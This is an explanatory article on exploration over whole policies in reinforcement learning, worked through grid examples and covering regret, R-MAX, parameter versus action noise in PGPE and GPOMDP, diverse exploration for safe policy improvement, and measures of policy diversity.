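# Exploration over whole policies in reinforcement learning

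## Policies, returns and the levels at which an agent can explore

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to behave by acting and collecting rewards. The agent starts with little or no knowledge of its surroundings, so it has to try things out, which is called exploration. Most exploration methods work on single actions, with the agent occasionally doing something other than what currently looks best. In exploration over whole policies, the agent picks a policy, which is a complete way of behaving, follows it from the start of a task to the end, and picks again for the next attempt. This approach appeals most where an operator wants the agent to improve but cannot let it behave badly while it learns.

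### A grid of sixteen squares

A four-by-four grid is enough to define the basic terms. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach the top-right one. Every step earns a reward of −1, so shorter paths are better. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (Cohen, Yu and Wright, 2018) motivates its method, diverse exploration, with the same grid but adds a diagonal step. Here the agent can move only up, down, left and right, which makes the sums easier to follow.

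The square the agent stands on is the state, and the move it makes is the action. Each action produces a reward and a next state. On the grid the next state is certain, so a step right from the start always lands one square to the right, and a step into a wall leaves the agent where it was. In general the next state can be random, as on an icy grid where the agent sometimes slips, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together form a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. One attempt, from start to goal, is an episode, and the record of its states, actions and rewards is a trajectory.

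The return of a trajectory τ is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards at a discount:

R(τ) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, the shortest route, which takes six steps, has a return of −6, and a ten-step route has a return of −10. With γ = 0.9, the returns are about −4.7 and −6.5. Cohen and colleagues rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1 by subtracting a lower bound and dividing by the difference between the upper and lower bounds.

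A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of taking each action (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*). A deterministic policy, such as "go right until the wall, then up", puts all the probability on one action per state. A stochastic policy spreads the probability, for instance by tossing a coin between up and right wherever both lead towards the goal. The performance of a policy is its expected return, the average over all the trajectories it might produce. Both example policies always reach the goal in six steps, so both have a performance of −6, and no policy does better. In general, a Markov decision process can have several optimal policies, all with the same value, and in the finite case at least one of them is deterministic (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

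Regret measures what learning costs. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, define it over T episodes as

Regret = Σₜ [ J(π*) − J(πₜ) ]

where J(π) is the performance of policy π, π* is the best policy and πₜ is the policy that the agent ran in episode t. (If the agent picks πₜ at random, the sum takes the average over that choice.) Suppose the agent spends four episodes on ten-step policies and then finds a six-step one. Each of the four cost it 4 points against the best policy, so its regret is 16, and it stays at 16 however long the agent continues.

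### Why the agent has to explore

Now suppose that the agent's first successful route took ten steps and that it keeps repeating this route. Its regret grows by 4 with every episode, without limit. The agent cannot discover the mistake from its data, which contain only the squares and moves of the ten-step route. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, compares such an agent to a shopper who always takes the same way to the supermarket.

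An informative action can lower an agent's current return but raise later ones, just as trying a new route may waste time or reveal a better way. This is called the exploration–exploitation trade-off. Exploration methods differ in the unit that the agent varies, and the grid shows three possibilities.

The simplest rule for exploring one action at a time is epsilon-greedy. At each step, the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently rates highest. In Murphy's version, the random pick can also be the highest-rated action, so with two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes that action 95% of the time and the other 5%. The rule ignores the size of the gap between the estimated rewards, so these percentages are the same whether the estimates are 9.00 and 1.00 or 5.10 and 4.90.

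With the grid's four moves and ε = 0.1, each move other than the favourite has a 2.5% chance at each step. Single stray steps are therefore common, but longer detours are rare, since three particular off-route moves in a row have a chance of 0.025³, or one in 64,000. After most stray steps the agent turns back towards what it already rates highly, which Murphy calls "dithering". If ε stays fixed, the agent keeps wasting steps on random moves indefinitely, even after it has found the best route, so designers usually let ε shrink over time.

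A state-level method tracks where the agent has been. Commonly, the agent maximises the sum of the real reward and a bonus, which is large for state–action pairs it has rarely tried and shrinks as the count rises. The classic example, *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002), more crudely classes each pair as either "known" or "unknown". The agent keeps a model in which each unknown pair gives the highest possible reward and leads to an imaginary state that goes on giving it for ever. It computes the best plan for this model and follows it until some pair has been visited often enough to become known. Then it replaces its assumptions about that pair with the observed frequencies and plans again.

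Suppose the highest possible reward per step on the grid is 0. Known steps give a reward of -1 and the agent treats untried ones as giving 0, so from the start corner it heads for the nearest move it has not tried. Every square except the goal is less than six steps from the start, so every untried move looks better than the finished route. The agent therefore tries all sixty moves on the fifteen squares, including those that bump into a wall, before it settles on a six-step path. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that the agent, while it follows its plan, either earns close to the best achievable average reward or has a good chance of learning something new, and that with high probability it gets near the optimum in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem.

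A polynomial number of visits can still be very large. Their proof counts a state-action pair as known only after more than (4NTR/ε)³ visits, where N is the number of states, T the planning horizon, R the maximum reward and ε here the tolerated error. With 16 states, a horizon of six and an error of a tenth of the maximum reward, that is about 57 billion visits. On a grid without slipping, the agent learns all there is to know about a move by trying it once.

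An agent that explores by policy chooses its whole route before setting out. In one episode it goes right along the bottom and then up the side, and in the next it goes up the side and then right along the top. Together these routes cover the twelve squares of the border. Two staircase routes through the middle, one starting with a step right and the other with a step up, cover the remaining four. After these four episodes the agent has visited every square of the grid with zero regret, because each route took the minimum six steps.

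The agent that rotates among the four routes has learned less than the R-MAX agent, only twenty of the sixty moves. Of the forty it skipped, thirty-six lead backwards or into a wall, so not knowing them does little harm on this grid. The example also favors the method because every square lies on some shortest route. If the valuable discovery lies off every route that already looks good, rotating among good routes will miss it. The agent also needed some reason to believe that the four routes were good before it walked them.

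The boundaries between the levels are less clear than the grid suggests. R-MAX also computes a whole policy and follows it for a while, but it counts as state-level because unfamiliar states make that policy attractive. Authors also classify methods differently. Cohen and colleagues place both epsilon-greedy and R-MAX at the "state" level and contrast their own method with them. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups diversity of policies with diversity of actions, separately from methods that seek out poorly known states. *When should agents explore?* (2021) instead classifies exploration by duration, from exploration the agent decides on anew at each step to exploration that lasts an entire episode or experiment.

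### Two kinds of randomness

A stochastic policy is easy to confuse with a random choice among policies, since both make the agent behave differently from one episode to the next. The two staircases show the difference. They separate at the start corner, meet on the second and third squares of the diagonal, and separate again after each meeting before reaching the goal.

An agent that tosses a coin at the start and follows the chosen staircase to the end has two possible routes, each with probability 1/2. An agent that runs a single stochastic policy, tossing a new coin at each of the three places where the staircases part, has eight possible routes, each with probability 1/8. Counting how often each agent moves up or right on each square would reveal no difference between them. But within an episode, the first agent's three choices always agree, while the second agent's usually do not.

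Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, put this formally for policies with adjustable numbers, or parameters, θ. Let μ_θ(s) be the action that a deterministic policy with parameters θ takes in state s. Noise on the actions gives

aₜ = μ_θ(sₜ) + εₜ, with a new εₜ at every step,

while noise on the parameters gives

aₜ = μ_{θ+ε}(sₜ), with one ε for the whole trajectory.

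An agent can explore by drawing its policy's parameters at the start of each episode from a distribution called a hyperpolicy. Within that episode, it takes the same action whenever it returns to the same state. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this consistency as the usual benefit of parameter noise, and adds that the approach gets harder as the number of parameters grows.

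An agent can explore at both levels at once, by varying its policy and by randomizing its actions. In the protocol of Foster and Rakhlin, the learner may draw a policy at random for each episode, and that policy may itself be stochastic. Diverse exploration similarly rotates among several stochastic policies. Cohen and colleagues considered getting all the exploration from one safe stochastic policy, but judged that this often works poorly because a policy that has to perform well can include only a little randomness. Several policies can differ greatly from one another while each stays close to its own good route.

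### Learning from several good policies

Cohen and colleagues' proposal addresses a problem they call fast and safe improvement. A user supplies a starting policy, a lower bound on performance and a confidence level. The agent should improve its performance as much as it can in a limited number of rounds, and in each round the policies it runs must meet the bound with at least the stated confidence. A policy that does so is called "safe", but because the bound applies to average return, a safe policy may still occasionally enter a dangerous state in a single episode. Cohen and colleagues distinguish this kind of safety from the kind that means avoiding dangerous states and actions.

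The solution assumes that, in almost all cases, "there exist different safe policies with similar performance for ...". An agent can then run several of these policies and collect more varied data than any one would give, with little or no loss in performance. Cohen and colleagues support this claim about typical problems by example; even the plain grid has 512 optimal policies. They also note that it fails in a corridor with two actions, left and right, and the goal at one end, because all the better policies are much alike. Variety also tends to run out as policies approach the optimum.

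The method built on this idea runs in a loop. In an example with made-up but plausible numbers, the operator has one trusted policy and a budget of 40 episodes per round.

1. The agent runs the trusted policy for 40 episodes. It labels each trajectory with the policy that produced it, and puts a fifth of the trajectories (8) in a training set and the rest (32) in a test set.
2. From the training set it learns, say, ten candidate policies. The first learns from all the training data and the others from random resamples of it, so that they come out different.
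3. It tests the candidates on the 32 trajectories that played no part in their training. None of the candidates has run yet, so the agent estimates their returns by importance sampling: it reweights each old trajectory by how likely the candidate and the old policy were to produce it. A candidate passes if a cautious estimate of its performance clears the bound.
4. Suppose four pass. They replace the trusted policy, and the agent divides the next 40 episodes equally, ten to each. The new trajectories join the old ones in the two sets, and the agent returns to step 2.

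If no candidate passes, the agent keeps running the policies it already has, so a failed round takes time but doesn't reduce performance. The bound rises as the deployed policies improve. If the agent generates only one candidate per round, the loop becomes ordinary safe policy improvement, which Cohen and colleagues used as their baseline.

A designer can also produce the candidates by shifting parameters and can divide the episodes among them unequally. *Diverse Exploration via Conjugate Policies for Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shifts parameters in this way to extend the idea to policies that learn by following a gradient. Foster and Rakhlin point out that the whole problem can be viewed as a bandit, the standard model of repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. Here the options are policies and the payoffs are returns. Theorists use this view to bound regret, but it leaves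 out the information the learner gets from seeing every state and reward along the way as well as the final score. By walking along one staircase, the learner therefore also gets information about every other route that shares some of its squares.

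## Deciding whether to explore by action, by state or by policy

All four routes on the grid were good, so the agent lost nothing by rotating among them. Exploration is harder when the agent earns nothing until it has made a long run of correct choices. In a simple example, the agent starts on the first of ten squares in a row and chooses left or right on each. Going right takes it to the next square, and going right from the tenth earns a reward of 1. Going left from any square ends the episode with no reward, so the agent has to go right ten times in a row to earn anything.

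An agent that tosses a fair coin on every square succeeds with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or on average once in 1,024 episodes. If it tosses the coin only once, at the start, to choose between the policies "always left" and "always right", it succeeds half the time.

Choosing early does not by itself explain this gain. Suppose the agent tosses ten coins before it sets out, one per square, and writes the results down as a deterministic policy: right on square 1, left on square 2, and so on. If it follows that policy to the end, it still succeeds only once in 1,024 episodes on average, because all ten coins have to come up "right". *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) proves more generally that any stochastic policy is equivalent to drawing a deterministic one at the start of the episode, provided that the draw makes an independent choice for each state and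 time step. The agent can toss all its coins in advance and look up each result when it reaches the state, without changing the probabilities.

So the gain comes from linking the choices across squares, which assumes something about the task. If the rewarded sequence were right, right, left, right and so on, with any wrong move ending the episode, an agent choosing between "always left" and "always right" would never find it, while the coin-tosser would still have a 1 in 1,024 chance. Averaged over all 1,024 possible rewarded sequences, every way of choosing has the same chance of success in the first episode, because the probabilities it gives to the sequences add up to 1. Linking helps only if good policies tend to be regular, as they often are in physical tasks. For example, a robot that should lean left at one angle should usually also lean left at a slightly larger one.

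Designers mostly create links by giving a policy parameters that each affect many states. If a controller's force is θ times its position, one change to θ alters the force everywhere. A policy with a separate parameter for every state has no such links, and drawing its parameters independently brings back the ten coins. (Posterior sampling, in which the agent draws one possible version of the task from its beliefs and follows the best policy for it, gets its links from those beliefs.)

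State-level exploration works here without assuming that the correct moves follow a regular pattern. An agent that uses the R-MAX rule and learns each move from one try loses at most one episode to the wrong move at each square, so it reaches the reward by the eleventh episode, whichever sequence is rewarded. But it must tell the squares apart and remember what it tried on each, and it benefits because a wrong move ends the episode at once.

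### Mixtures and stochastic policies

One objection is that a distribution over policies is just another stochastic policy, since it also gives each action some probability. This is correct on the ten squares, where tossing a coin between "always left" and "always right" produces the same episodes, with the same probabilities, as the stochastic policy "toss a coin on square 1 and go right on all the others".

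Kuhn's theorem, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn formalised in 1953, generalises this point in game theory. It applies to players with perfect recall, who remember all their past moves and everything they knew when they made them. Such a player can draw a complete plan at random before the game or draw each move at random during play. For every way of drawing plans, there is a way of drawing moves that gives every outcome the same probability, and vice versa. The drawn moves may depend on everything the player remembers, whereas a policy here depends only on the present state. This difference doesn't matter on the ten squares, because an agent on square 5 must have gone right four times.

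On the grid it did matter, because an agent on a square where the two staircases met could have been following either one. The effect on returns is clearer in a game of ten rounds, in which the agent sees only the round number and earns 1 each time it goes right. A mixture of "always left" and "always right" gives a return of either 0 or 10. No stochastic policy can match that distribution of returns, because its choice in round 5 cannot depend on what the agent did in round 1.

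Such a policy can still match the averages, as Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove. Write μ(s, a) for the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s during an episode, and μ(s) for its expected discounted number of visits to s. Take any way of behaving, including a mixture that the agent draws from at the start of each episode. Then the policy

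π̃(a | s) = μ(s, a) / μ(s)

has the same state-action frequencies. The result always holds when γ is below 1, and otherwise under a mild condition on the frequencies. In the ten-round game, the formula gives a fair coin in every round. Because expected return depends only on these frequencies, the coin-tosser and the mixture have the same performance, 5 points.

But the mixture's returns vary much more, with a standard deviation of 5 compared with about 1.6 for the coin-tosser. The mixture gets the full 10 points in half of its episodes, while the coin-tosser gets them in one of 1,024. Laroche and colleagues give an even smaller example, in which an agent repeats one action exactly n times and then ends the episode. With n = 9 and no discounting, the matching stochastic policy stops with probability 1/10 at each step. Both policies last ten steps on average, but the stochastic policy lasts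 exactly ten steps in only about 4% of episodes.

For exploration, the correlation between steps can matter more than the average. If the game had a hidden bonus for choosing right ten times in a row, the mixture would collect it in half of its episodes. A stochastic policy could match the mixture again if the state included the number of rights so far and the policy depended on it, but somebody would have to know to include that number, which the mixture doesn't need.

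An agent that draws whole policies can also record which one produced each trajectory, and it needs this information for importance sampling. Suppose it uses the mixture's episodes to estimate the return of "always right". Half of them consist of ten rights, which have probability 1/2 under the mixture and 1 under "always right", so each gets a weight of 2. The estimate is ½ × 2 × 10 = 10, which is correct. If the agent had kept only the state-action frequencies and treated the data as coming from the matching coin-tosser, it would have given those episodes a weight of 1,024 and estimated the return at 5,120. Methods that learn from single transitions avoid this problem, but Laroche and colleagues point out that the difference can matter for methods that learn from whole trajectories.

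Weights of this kind let a learner keep using old trajectories after its policy has changed. Standard policy-gradient methods discard them and need on the order of 1/ε² trajectories to bring the squared size of the gradient down to ε. Montenegro, Mansutti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence* that reusing all past trajectories reduces this to about 1/ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100 trajectories instead of 10,000 for ε = 0.01. The results extend to methods that vary parameters instead of actions.

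### Straight paths and random walks

A neural network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so it links states without anyone designing the links. *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (Adamczyk, 2025) studied the effect of this before any learning, using networks with random weights in a toy model without rewards.

When an agent keeps the same random weights, it moves in a nearly straight line at first. After t steps, its distance from the point it would have reached by simply repeating its first action is at most

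½ δ Lₐ L_π t²

where δ is the length of the largest possible step, Lₐ measures how strongly the next state responds to the action, and L_π measures how quickly the network's output changes from state to state. The formula assumes that the environment itself does not magnify small differences in position. With δ = Lₐ = 1 and L_π = 0.01, the limit is half a unit after ten steps but 50 units after a hundred, so it guarantees a straight path only for a short time. An agent that restarts from the same place with the same weights also repeats the same path, so it has to draw new weights between episodes to see anything new.

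When Adamczyk redrew the weights at every step, the agent diffused, wandering like a particle in a liquid. A random walk of 100 one-unit steps typically ends about 10 units from where it began, while a straight path ends 100 units away. But in a simulation with a barrier and a narrow opening, the straight paths often missed the opening, while the diffusing agents got through, but slowly. A hybrid that kept its weights for a number of steps and then began redrawing them explored more effectively than either. The evidence for this is a picture of trajectories, not a measured success rate.

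van Hoof, Tanneberg and Peters, in *Generalized Exploration in Policy Search*, had earlier tested settings in between on tasks with rewards. Their agent changes its parameters gradually during the episode:

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − β) θₜ + β θ̃

where θ̃ is a fresh random draw, with its variance adjusted so that the overall spread of the parameters stays constant. With β = 1 the agent draws new parameters at each step, and with β = 0 it keeps one set for the whole episode. With β = 0.15, the correlation between its parameters now and ten steps later is about 0.2.

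In a task of steering a moving mass to a target, agents with low β covered more positions, and those with intermediate values tended to learn fastest. Keeping one set of parameters per episode worked poorly for swinging up a pendulum and led to no improvement at balancing one. Van Hoof and colleagues suggest this is partly because the agent can test only one parameter set in each episode. Drawing new parameters at every step made the motion jerky, which wears out real robots. Early in the swing-up task, the difference between successive torques was over 50% larger with β = 1 than with β = 0.3.

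### Two ways to estimate a gradient

Policy-gradient methods repeatedly estimate the direction in which a small change to a policy's parameters would raise its expected return fastest, then take a step in that direction. To estimate this direction, the agent has to try variations. Montenegro and colleagues (2024) compare GPOMDP, a standard method that varies actions, with PGPE (parameter-exploring policy gradients), which varies parameters.

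In PGPE, the agent draws parameters θᵢ from a hyperpolicy ν_θ centred on θ, runs the deterministic policy with those parameters for one episode, and notes the return R(τᵢ). After N episodes its estimate of the gradient is

(1/N) Σᵢ ∇log ν_θ(θᵢ) R(τᵢ).

For Gaussian noise with variance σ², the term ∇log ν_θ(θᵢ) is (θᵢ − θ)/σ², so each draw moves the centre θ towards itself in proportion to its return. Suppose θ = 2 and σ = 1, and the agent draws 2.5 and 1.5, with returns of 10 and 6. The gradient estimate is (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6)/2 = 1, so the agent increases θ.

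In GPOMDP, the agent runs a stochastic policy π_θ and computes

(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ [ Σₖ≤ₜ ∇log π_θ(aₖ | sₖ) ] γᵗ rₜ

counting steps from 0. Each ∇log π_θ(aₖ | sₖ) is the direction that would make the action at step k more likely. The agent credits each reward to all the actions up to that point and to none after it, since a later action cannot have caused an earlier reward.

The two estimates are noisy for different reasons. GPOMDP adds fresh randomness at every step, so a reward late in a long episode depends on the noise in all the earlier actions. Its variance bound grows with the number of action dimensions, d_A (the number of motors, for example), and contains an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter, which is 100 when γ = 0.99. PGPE draws noise only once per episode, but perturbs every parameter at once, so its variance bound grows with the number of parameters,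 d_Θ.

With either method, engineers often want to switch the noise off after learning, because a robot or an industrial plant should behave predictably. Montenegro and colleagues prove that this changes the expected return by at most L√d σ, where d is d_Θ for parameter noise and d_A for action noise, and L measures how steeply the return can change. The parameters that perform best with noise, when used without it, fall short of the best deterministic policy by at most twice that amount. In their worst-case example, the shortfall is at least 0.28 L√d σ, so no analysis can improve the bound by more than a constant factor.

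In that example, the reward rises steeply to a peak and falls half as steeply on the other side. A noisy agent does best slightly past the peak, on the gentle slope, because slipping down the steep side loses more reward. When the noise is turned off, the agent stays there and earns slightly less than the maximum. Less noise would bring it closer to the peak but make the gradient estimates worse, since their variance grows as 1/σ².

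### Where the bounds cross

Montenegro and colleagues use these results to derive how many trajectories are enough to reach an accuracy of ε. They assume that the gradient vanishes only where the return is already close to the best. The table leaves out logarithms, constants and a factor that both methods share. "Smooth" means that rewards, transition probabilities and the controller's actions change without sudden bends. The last two columns come from setting the bounds equal, assuming that the omitted constants are the same in both and, in the fixed-noise rows, that σ is too.

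| Setting | PGPE | GPOMDP | PGPE's bound is lower if d_Θ is below | Threshold for d_A = 6, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise, smooth | d_Θ / (σ²(1−γ)⁵ε³) | d_A / (σ²(1−γ)⁶ε³) | d_A / (1−γ) | 600 |
| Fixed noise, not smooth | d_Θ² / (σ⁴(1−γ)⁴ε³) | d_A² / (σ⁴(1−γ)⁵ε³) | d_A / √(1−γ) | 60 |
| Noise matched to ε, smooth | d_Θ² / ((1−γ)⁹ε⁵) | d_A² / ((1−γ)¹⁰ε⁵) | d_A / √(1−γ) | 60 |
| Noise matched to ε, not smooth | d_Θ⁴ / ((1−γ)¹²ε⁷) | d_A⁴ / ((1−γ)¹³ε⁷) | d_A / (1−γ)^¼ | 19 |

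HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner with 17 state variables and 6 action dimensions. A linear controller for it has 17 × 6 = 102 parameters, well below the threshold of 600, so the bound for fixed noise and a smooth task favours exploring by parameters. A small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units has 1,830 parameters, counting biases, which is above the threshold, so the bound favours exploring by actions.

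The result for the linear controller, however, is sensitive to how the noise is set. If the noise is fixed, both methods are left with an extra loss, proportional to √d, when it is switched off. With equal constants, this loss is about four times as large for 102 parameters as for 6 actions, a difference not included in the threshold of 600. If the designer reduces the noise until the loss fits within ε, the threshold drops to 60, and the comparison favors action noise for the linear controller as well.

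All these figures are upper bounds on the number of trajectories needed, so one or both methods may need far fewer. There is also little reason to expect the hidden constants to be equal in a real task.

### What the experiments found

Montenegro and colleagues also ran both methods with linear controllers on three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the snake-like Swimmer. Each run used 2,000 updates of 100 trajectories each. They tried five noise levels from σ² = 0.01 to σ² = 100, repeated each setting five times, and compared the best resulting deterministic policies. The episodes had a fixed length and no discounting, so the thresholds below use episode length in place of 1/(1 − γ).

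| Task | Action dimensions | Parameters | Episode length | Threshold, fixed noise | Threshold, matched noise | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 2 | 16 | 200 | 400 | 28 | PGPE |
| Hopper | 3 | 33 | 100 | 300 | 30 | GPOMDP |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 102 | 100 | 600 | 60 | GPOMDP |

The fixed-noise threshold for smooth tasks predicts that PGPE wins on all three tasks, which is wrong for two of them. The matched-noise threshold predicts all three results correctly, although Hopper is a close call and three tasks are too few to confirm a formula. The best noise level was always 1 or 10, never the smallest or largest value, so both too little and too much exploration hurt performance.

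Further tests on Swimmer varied one factor at a time. With the linear controller, the methods did about equally well on episodes of 100 steps, and PGPE did better at 200. With a 1,344-parameter network in place of the 16-parameter controller, PGPE found worse policies at both lengths. GPOMDP handled the network at 100 steps but did much worse with it at 200. More parameters can evidently hurt exploration with action noise too, which a bound containing only d_A does not predict.

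These experiments kept the noise constant, whereas practitioners usually change it during training. *Convergence Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods with Dynamic Stochasticity* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2025) analyses two ways of changing it. The first lowers the noise in phases on a preset schedule and reaches the best deterministic policy with about 1/ε⁵ trajectories. Constant noise has the same rate only if it is tiny from the start. The second learns the noise level as an extra parameter and needs only about 1/ε³ trajectories, but the proof requires stronger assumptions and shows that the method reaches the best noisy policy, not the best deterministic one.

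On Swimmer, with 200-step episodes, parameter noise reached a final return of 60 to 61 whether the noise level followed a schedule or the agent learned it. Action noise reached about 29 on either of two schedules and about 50 when the agent learned the noise level. Montenegro and colleagues attribute the low scores to schedules that can lower the noise too soon and leave the agent stuck in a local optimum, which an agent that can raise its noise again may escape. Switching the noise off at the end changed the return by little more than a point in every case, so on this task the choice of noise level affected the return far more than removing the noise did.

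### Comparing the three levels

Exploring by policy suits long episodes and controllers with few parameters, while adding noise to the actions suits short episodes and controllers with many parameters. The main reason to explore by state is that neither of these methods gives the agent a systematic way to seek out what it has not yet tried.

| Level | What it costs in return | When it finds distant rewards | What the agent needs to know |
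|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Stray steps in every episode for as long as the noise stays on | When a few lucky steps are enough; the chance shrinks exponentially with the number of steps that have to go right | Only its current policy |
| State | Visits to unfamiliar states, good or bad, until they are familiar | When it can recognise what it has not tried and plan a way there | How often it has tried each action in each state, or a substitute for such counts, and enough about the task to plan |
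| Policy | The gap between the best policy and the ones it runs: almost nothing if all are good, up to a whole episode's return if one is bad | When one of its policies leads there, which depends on how they link choices across states | A set or distribution of policies that suits the task and, where losses matter, evidence that each is good before it runs |

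## Producing different policies that perform about equally well

An agent that explores over whole policies needs a set of good ones to choose from, and the four-by-four grid has many. On the nine squares outside the top row and the right-hand column, moving up and moving right are equally good. On the other squares, only one move is best. There are therefore 2⁹ = 512 optimal deterministic policies.

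Cohen and colleagues added a diagonal step, up and to the right, which cuts the shortest route from six steps to three and makes all 512 policies suboptimal. Three of the nine squares lie on the diagonal that leads to the goal, where the diagonal step is the only optimal move. On each of the other six, one of the straight moves is just as good, so there are 2⁶ = 64 optimal policies.

To study suboptimal policies, they enumerated the 5⁹ policies, about two million, that take any of the five moves on the nine squares and the best move elsewhere. They scored each policy by its total extra steps over all starting squares, and compared policies by counting the squares on which their moves differ. Two policies of similar quality could differ on all nine squares. Policies closer to the optimum were fewer and more alike, and two optimal policies can differ on at most six squares.

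The corridor where the only moves are left and right offers almost no choice of policy, because a deterministic policy that goes left on any square between start and goal never gets past that square. Stochastic policies can reach the goal, but they differ mainly in how much time they waste. In this corridor, diverse exploration works like ordinary safe policy improvement.

### Different policies that behave alike

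Counting the squares on which policies differ overstates their variety, because a policy's choices matter only on squares that the agent reaches. The 512 optimal policies of the plain grid produce only 20 different routes from the bottom-left corner. Sixty-four of these policies take the same route, right along the bottom and then up the side, even though two of them can differ on six squares.

The diagonal step makes this worse. The start lies on the diagonal, where the diagonal step is the only best move, so all 64 optimal policies take the same three steps to the goal. An agent that rotated among them would learn no more than one that repeated a single policy. (Cohen and colleagues deployed stochastic policies, which can stray from the diagonal.)

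One remedy is to compare policies only on the states they visit. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this to measure how much behaviour varies between training runs. It argues that a fixed outside set of states is useful for comparing policies state by state, but does not measure how much their behaviour varies when they are run.

The usual measure at a single state is the KL divergence:

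KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) = Σₐ π₁(a | s) log [ π₁(a | s) / π₂(a | s) ]

If one policy goes right with probability 0.9 and up with probability 0.1, and the other does the reverse, the divergence is about 1.76. If the second policy never goes right, the divergence is infinite. For two deterministic policies, the divergence at each state is therefore either zero or infinite, so it cannot rank such policies by how different they are.

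Other measures can produce a ranking that looks wrong. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) compares optimal policies on a five-by-five grid. Two stay near the diagonal and a third follows the edge, so most people would call the first two more alike. The earth mover's distance in the table is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another, counting how much has to move and how far.

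| Measure | Two policies near the diagonal | One near the diagonal, one along the edge |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence between actions | infinite | infinite |
| Earth mover's distance between actions | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Straight-line (L2) distance between actions | 2.6 | 1 |
| Straight-line (L2) distance between visited states | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Earth mover's distance between visited states | 5.7 | 11.3 |

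Measures that compare actions can exaggerate the difference between policies. Two neighbouring staircase-shaped paths on a grid may make opposite moves at nearly every step and still stay within a square of each other. Fu and colleagues point out that a team in a football game can get a high diversity score by having one idle player in the backfield act at random. Comparing how often the policies visit each state removes some of these errors but ignores the distance between states, so two routes with no square in common get the same score whether they run side by side or along opposite edges of the grid.

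Fu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the distance between visited states. This distance is easy to define for positions on a grid and harder to define for camera images. The human ranking is also not always right for exploration. Two neighbouring staircases look alike, but they give the agent data about different squares. That data is as new as data from the far edge if the agent learns about each square separately, but an agent with a neural network that generalises between neighbouring squares would probably learn more from the far edge.

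*AutoQD* (2025) notes that, under standard assumptions, state-action frequencies correspond one to one with policies that depend only on the present state. But they cannot distinguish an agent that randomly picks one of two staircases at the start of each episode from one that tosses a new coin wherever the staircases diverge.

A measure on whole trajectories can tell the two agents apart. Masood and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient*, use the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

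MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)] + E[k(y, y′)]

Here x and x′ are independent trajectories from one policy, y and y′ are independent trajectories from the other, and k measures how similar two trajectories are. Suppose k is 1 for identical routes and 0 otherwise. Two runs of the first agent match with probability 1/2, two runs of the second match with probability 1/8, and a run of the first matches a run of the second with probability 1/8. The result is 1/2 − 2/8 + 1/8 = 3/8, whereas two agents with the same distribution of routes would score 0. But this k treats all non-identical routes as equally different, so the designer again has to decide what counts as similar.

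Masood and Doshi-Velez also warn against comparing parameters, because two large networks can have very different parameters and behave in much the same way. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) studies the extreme case of policies with identical observable behaviour but different internal representations. Rotating among such policies gives an agent no new data, but ensembles of them could outperform single policies when conditions change.

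### Resampling the data and mixing in an old policy

The simplest way to get several policies is to run the same learning algorithm on slightly different data, as in the resampling step of diverse exploration. The agent trains the first candidate on all the data and each of the others on a bootstrap sample, which it draws with replacement from the training trajectories. With eight trajectories, for example, it draws eight times, and on average it misses about a third of them and picks some others more than once.

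Cohen and colleagues draw these samples separately within each round of data collection, so that every round is represented. With eight training trajectories per round, fewer than one in 2,900 plain resamples of the whole set would miss a given round, so this rule probably mainly keeps the rounds in equal proportion. A sample can still miss individual policies. If four policies contributed two trajectories each to a round, a sample would miss any given one of them 10% of the time.

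Ensemble methods often use bootstrap samples too, but they combine the resulting models into one, whereas diverse exploration keeps the policies separate.

The agent then mixes each candidate π with an earlier behaviour policy π₀:

μ(a | s) = (1 − α) π(a | s) + α π₀(a | s)

At each step, the mixed policy follows the old one with probability α. Mixing makes the candidate easier to approve because its return is easier to estimate from the old policy's data. Suppose the old policy chooses each of two moves half the time and the candidate always makes the first. The mixed policy then makes the first move 85% of the time with α = 0.3 and 55% with α = 0.9. A trajectory with ten first moves in a row would get an importance-sampling weight of 1,024 for the unmixed candidate, about 200 with α = 0.3 and 2.6 with α = 0.9. Smaller weights usually mean a less noisy estimate.

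A larger α makes the policies less varied. If two candidates always made opposite moves, their mixed policies would choose the first candidate's move 85% and 15% of the time with α = 0.3, but 55% and 45% of the time with α = 0.9. The mixing happens anew at each step, so it also breaks up sequences of linked choices. The chance that all ten moves come from the candidate is 2.8% with α = 0.3 and one in ten billion with α = 0.9.

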